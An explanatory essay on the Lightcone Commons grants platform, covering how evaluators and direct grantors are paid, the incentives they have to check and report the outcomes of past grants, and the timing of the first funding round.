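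Mowshowitz's experience suggests that evaluators at Lightcone Commons will be short of time. He has taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an older grants programme that works in much the same way. Its evaluators are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, and the latest had more than 200 applications, which leaves about nine minutes for each. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had always spent longer than 30 hours, sometimes several times longer, and still felt very short of time. At Lightcone Commons, staff screen the applications first and evaluators can ignore any outside their expertise. Mowshowitz planned to ignore those outside his, which should give him more time for the rest.

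#### What the fee rewards

An evaluator's fee depends on how much money funders trust them to direct. Someone who directs $2 million in a round earns $40,000, whether the projects later succeed or fail. Habryka described three parts of the job: ranking applications, explaining the ranking, and discussing it with other evaluators. His list doesn't include finding out what earlier grants produced, although an evaluator could do that when ranking someone who applies again.

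Funders who cared about results could still make it worthwhile for evaluators to check how their past recommendations turned out. Suppose an evaluator directs $2 million, earns a 2% fee on it, and spends ten hours checking, valuing that time at $100 an hour. They would recover the $1,000 if the findings persuaded funders to direct another $50,000 through them, an increase of only 2.5%. But if they report several failures and funders respond by moving 10% of the money elsewhere, they lose $4,000 in fees. An evaluator who expects that reaction has a reason not to check, or not to report what they find.

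New funders will have little besides an evaluator's reputation and writing to judge them by. Habryka suggested that funders spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching evaluators debate before deciding whom to trust. This can reveal careless reasoning, but it favours people who argue well, some of whom will be poor at picking projects. Competition may help, because an evaluator who thinks a rival is overrated can gain by showing funders that the rival's earlier picks failed. But few may want to do this in a small field where most of the evaluators know each other.

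Lightcone Commons could pay for follow-up by withholding part of evaluators' fees, say a quarter, until they report what each of their grants produced. In a $20 million round directed entirely by evaluators, this would set aside $100,000. With 200 grants, that is $500 per grant, or five hours of work at $100 an hour. Evaluators would still be reporting on their own choices, so someone else would need to check a sample of the reports.

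#### What later evaluators will be able to see

The platform should at least make past judgments easier to find. When an organisation applies again in a future round, evaluators will be able to read earlier comments about it, if the commenters made them widely visible. An evaluator can then see what a colleague hoped for and ask whether it happened, without relying on anyone's memory. This helps most with returning applicants, so grantees who never apply again could escape notice here too.

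Judging evaluators also depends on what they choose to write. Habryka strongly encourages them to explain their rankings but doesn't require it, and they can keep evaluations private or share them with only a few people. Applicants can edit their applications at any time after submitting them, so anyone comparing results with the original plan will need a copy of the funded version.

The rankings could be even more useful than the comments. Several evaluators will have ranked many of the same projects, including some that got no money. Two or three years later, a reviewer could check whose favourites did best. Lightcone Commons shows each ranking to all funders and evaluators by default, so the people deciding whom to trust could make this comparison themselves.

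#### Direct grantors

Lightcone Commons also has direct grantors, who work much like regrantors. A funder gives them a budget, and they can make grants without waiting for a round. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates money to it, the first $10,000 of that money goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to raise the budgets of people whose grants "ended up being evaluated as highly impactful", and to refund part of the cost of grants that nearly qualified.

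A grantor with $100,000 who makes ten equal grants would get $60,000 back if the next round funded six of the projects with at least $10,000 each. This gives funders an early sign of how good the grantor's choices were, without extra work. But with a round every three months, most six-month projects will be unfinished when evaluators decide, so the repayment mainly measures whether evaluators agree with the grantor. Someone who backs a good project that nobody else appreciates would not get the money back, although finding such projects is one of the main reasons to have independent grantors. Funders could correct for this by reviewing the unrepaid grants a year or two later and restoring the budgets of grantors whose choices turned out to be good.

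#### The first round

Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and planned to announce the recommendations by 23 October 2026. Funders have since settled the grants, according to *The commons without the tragedy*, Lightcone Commons' home page, which directs readers to a report on what the round funded. The platform's rules give funders two months after the final decision to send the money, so some grantees might not receive theirs until around the end of the year. No one can learn much about any evaluator's judgment from the first round's results before late 2027.

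The new money has already made some people nervous. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) wrote in November that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like 2022, when FTX's philanthropic fund gave many people their own budgets to grant from. Four years after those grants, he was still looking for concrete examples of which had done the most harm, and he asked what Lightcone Commons could do better. If a platform keeps its evaluators' rankings and reasons, funders could answer such a question much sooner by paying someone to review the grants.

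Paid evaluators are still short of time. Mowshowitz used to publish a long annual guide to charities for donors, and in July 2026 he planned to publish a new edition soon. By 1 December he hadn't had time to update it, so he offered readers a shorter account of his top picks instead (Mowshowitz 2026, *Giving Tuesday*).
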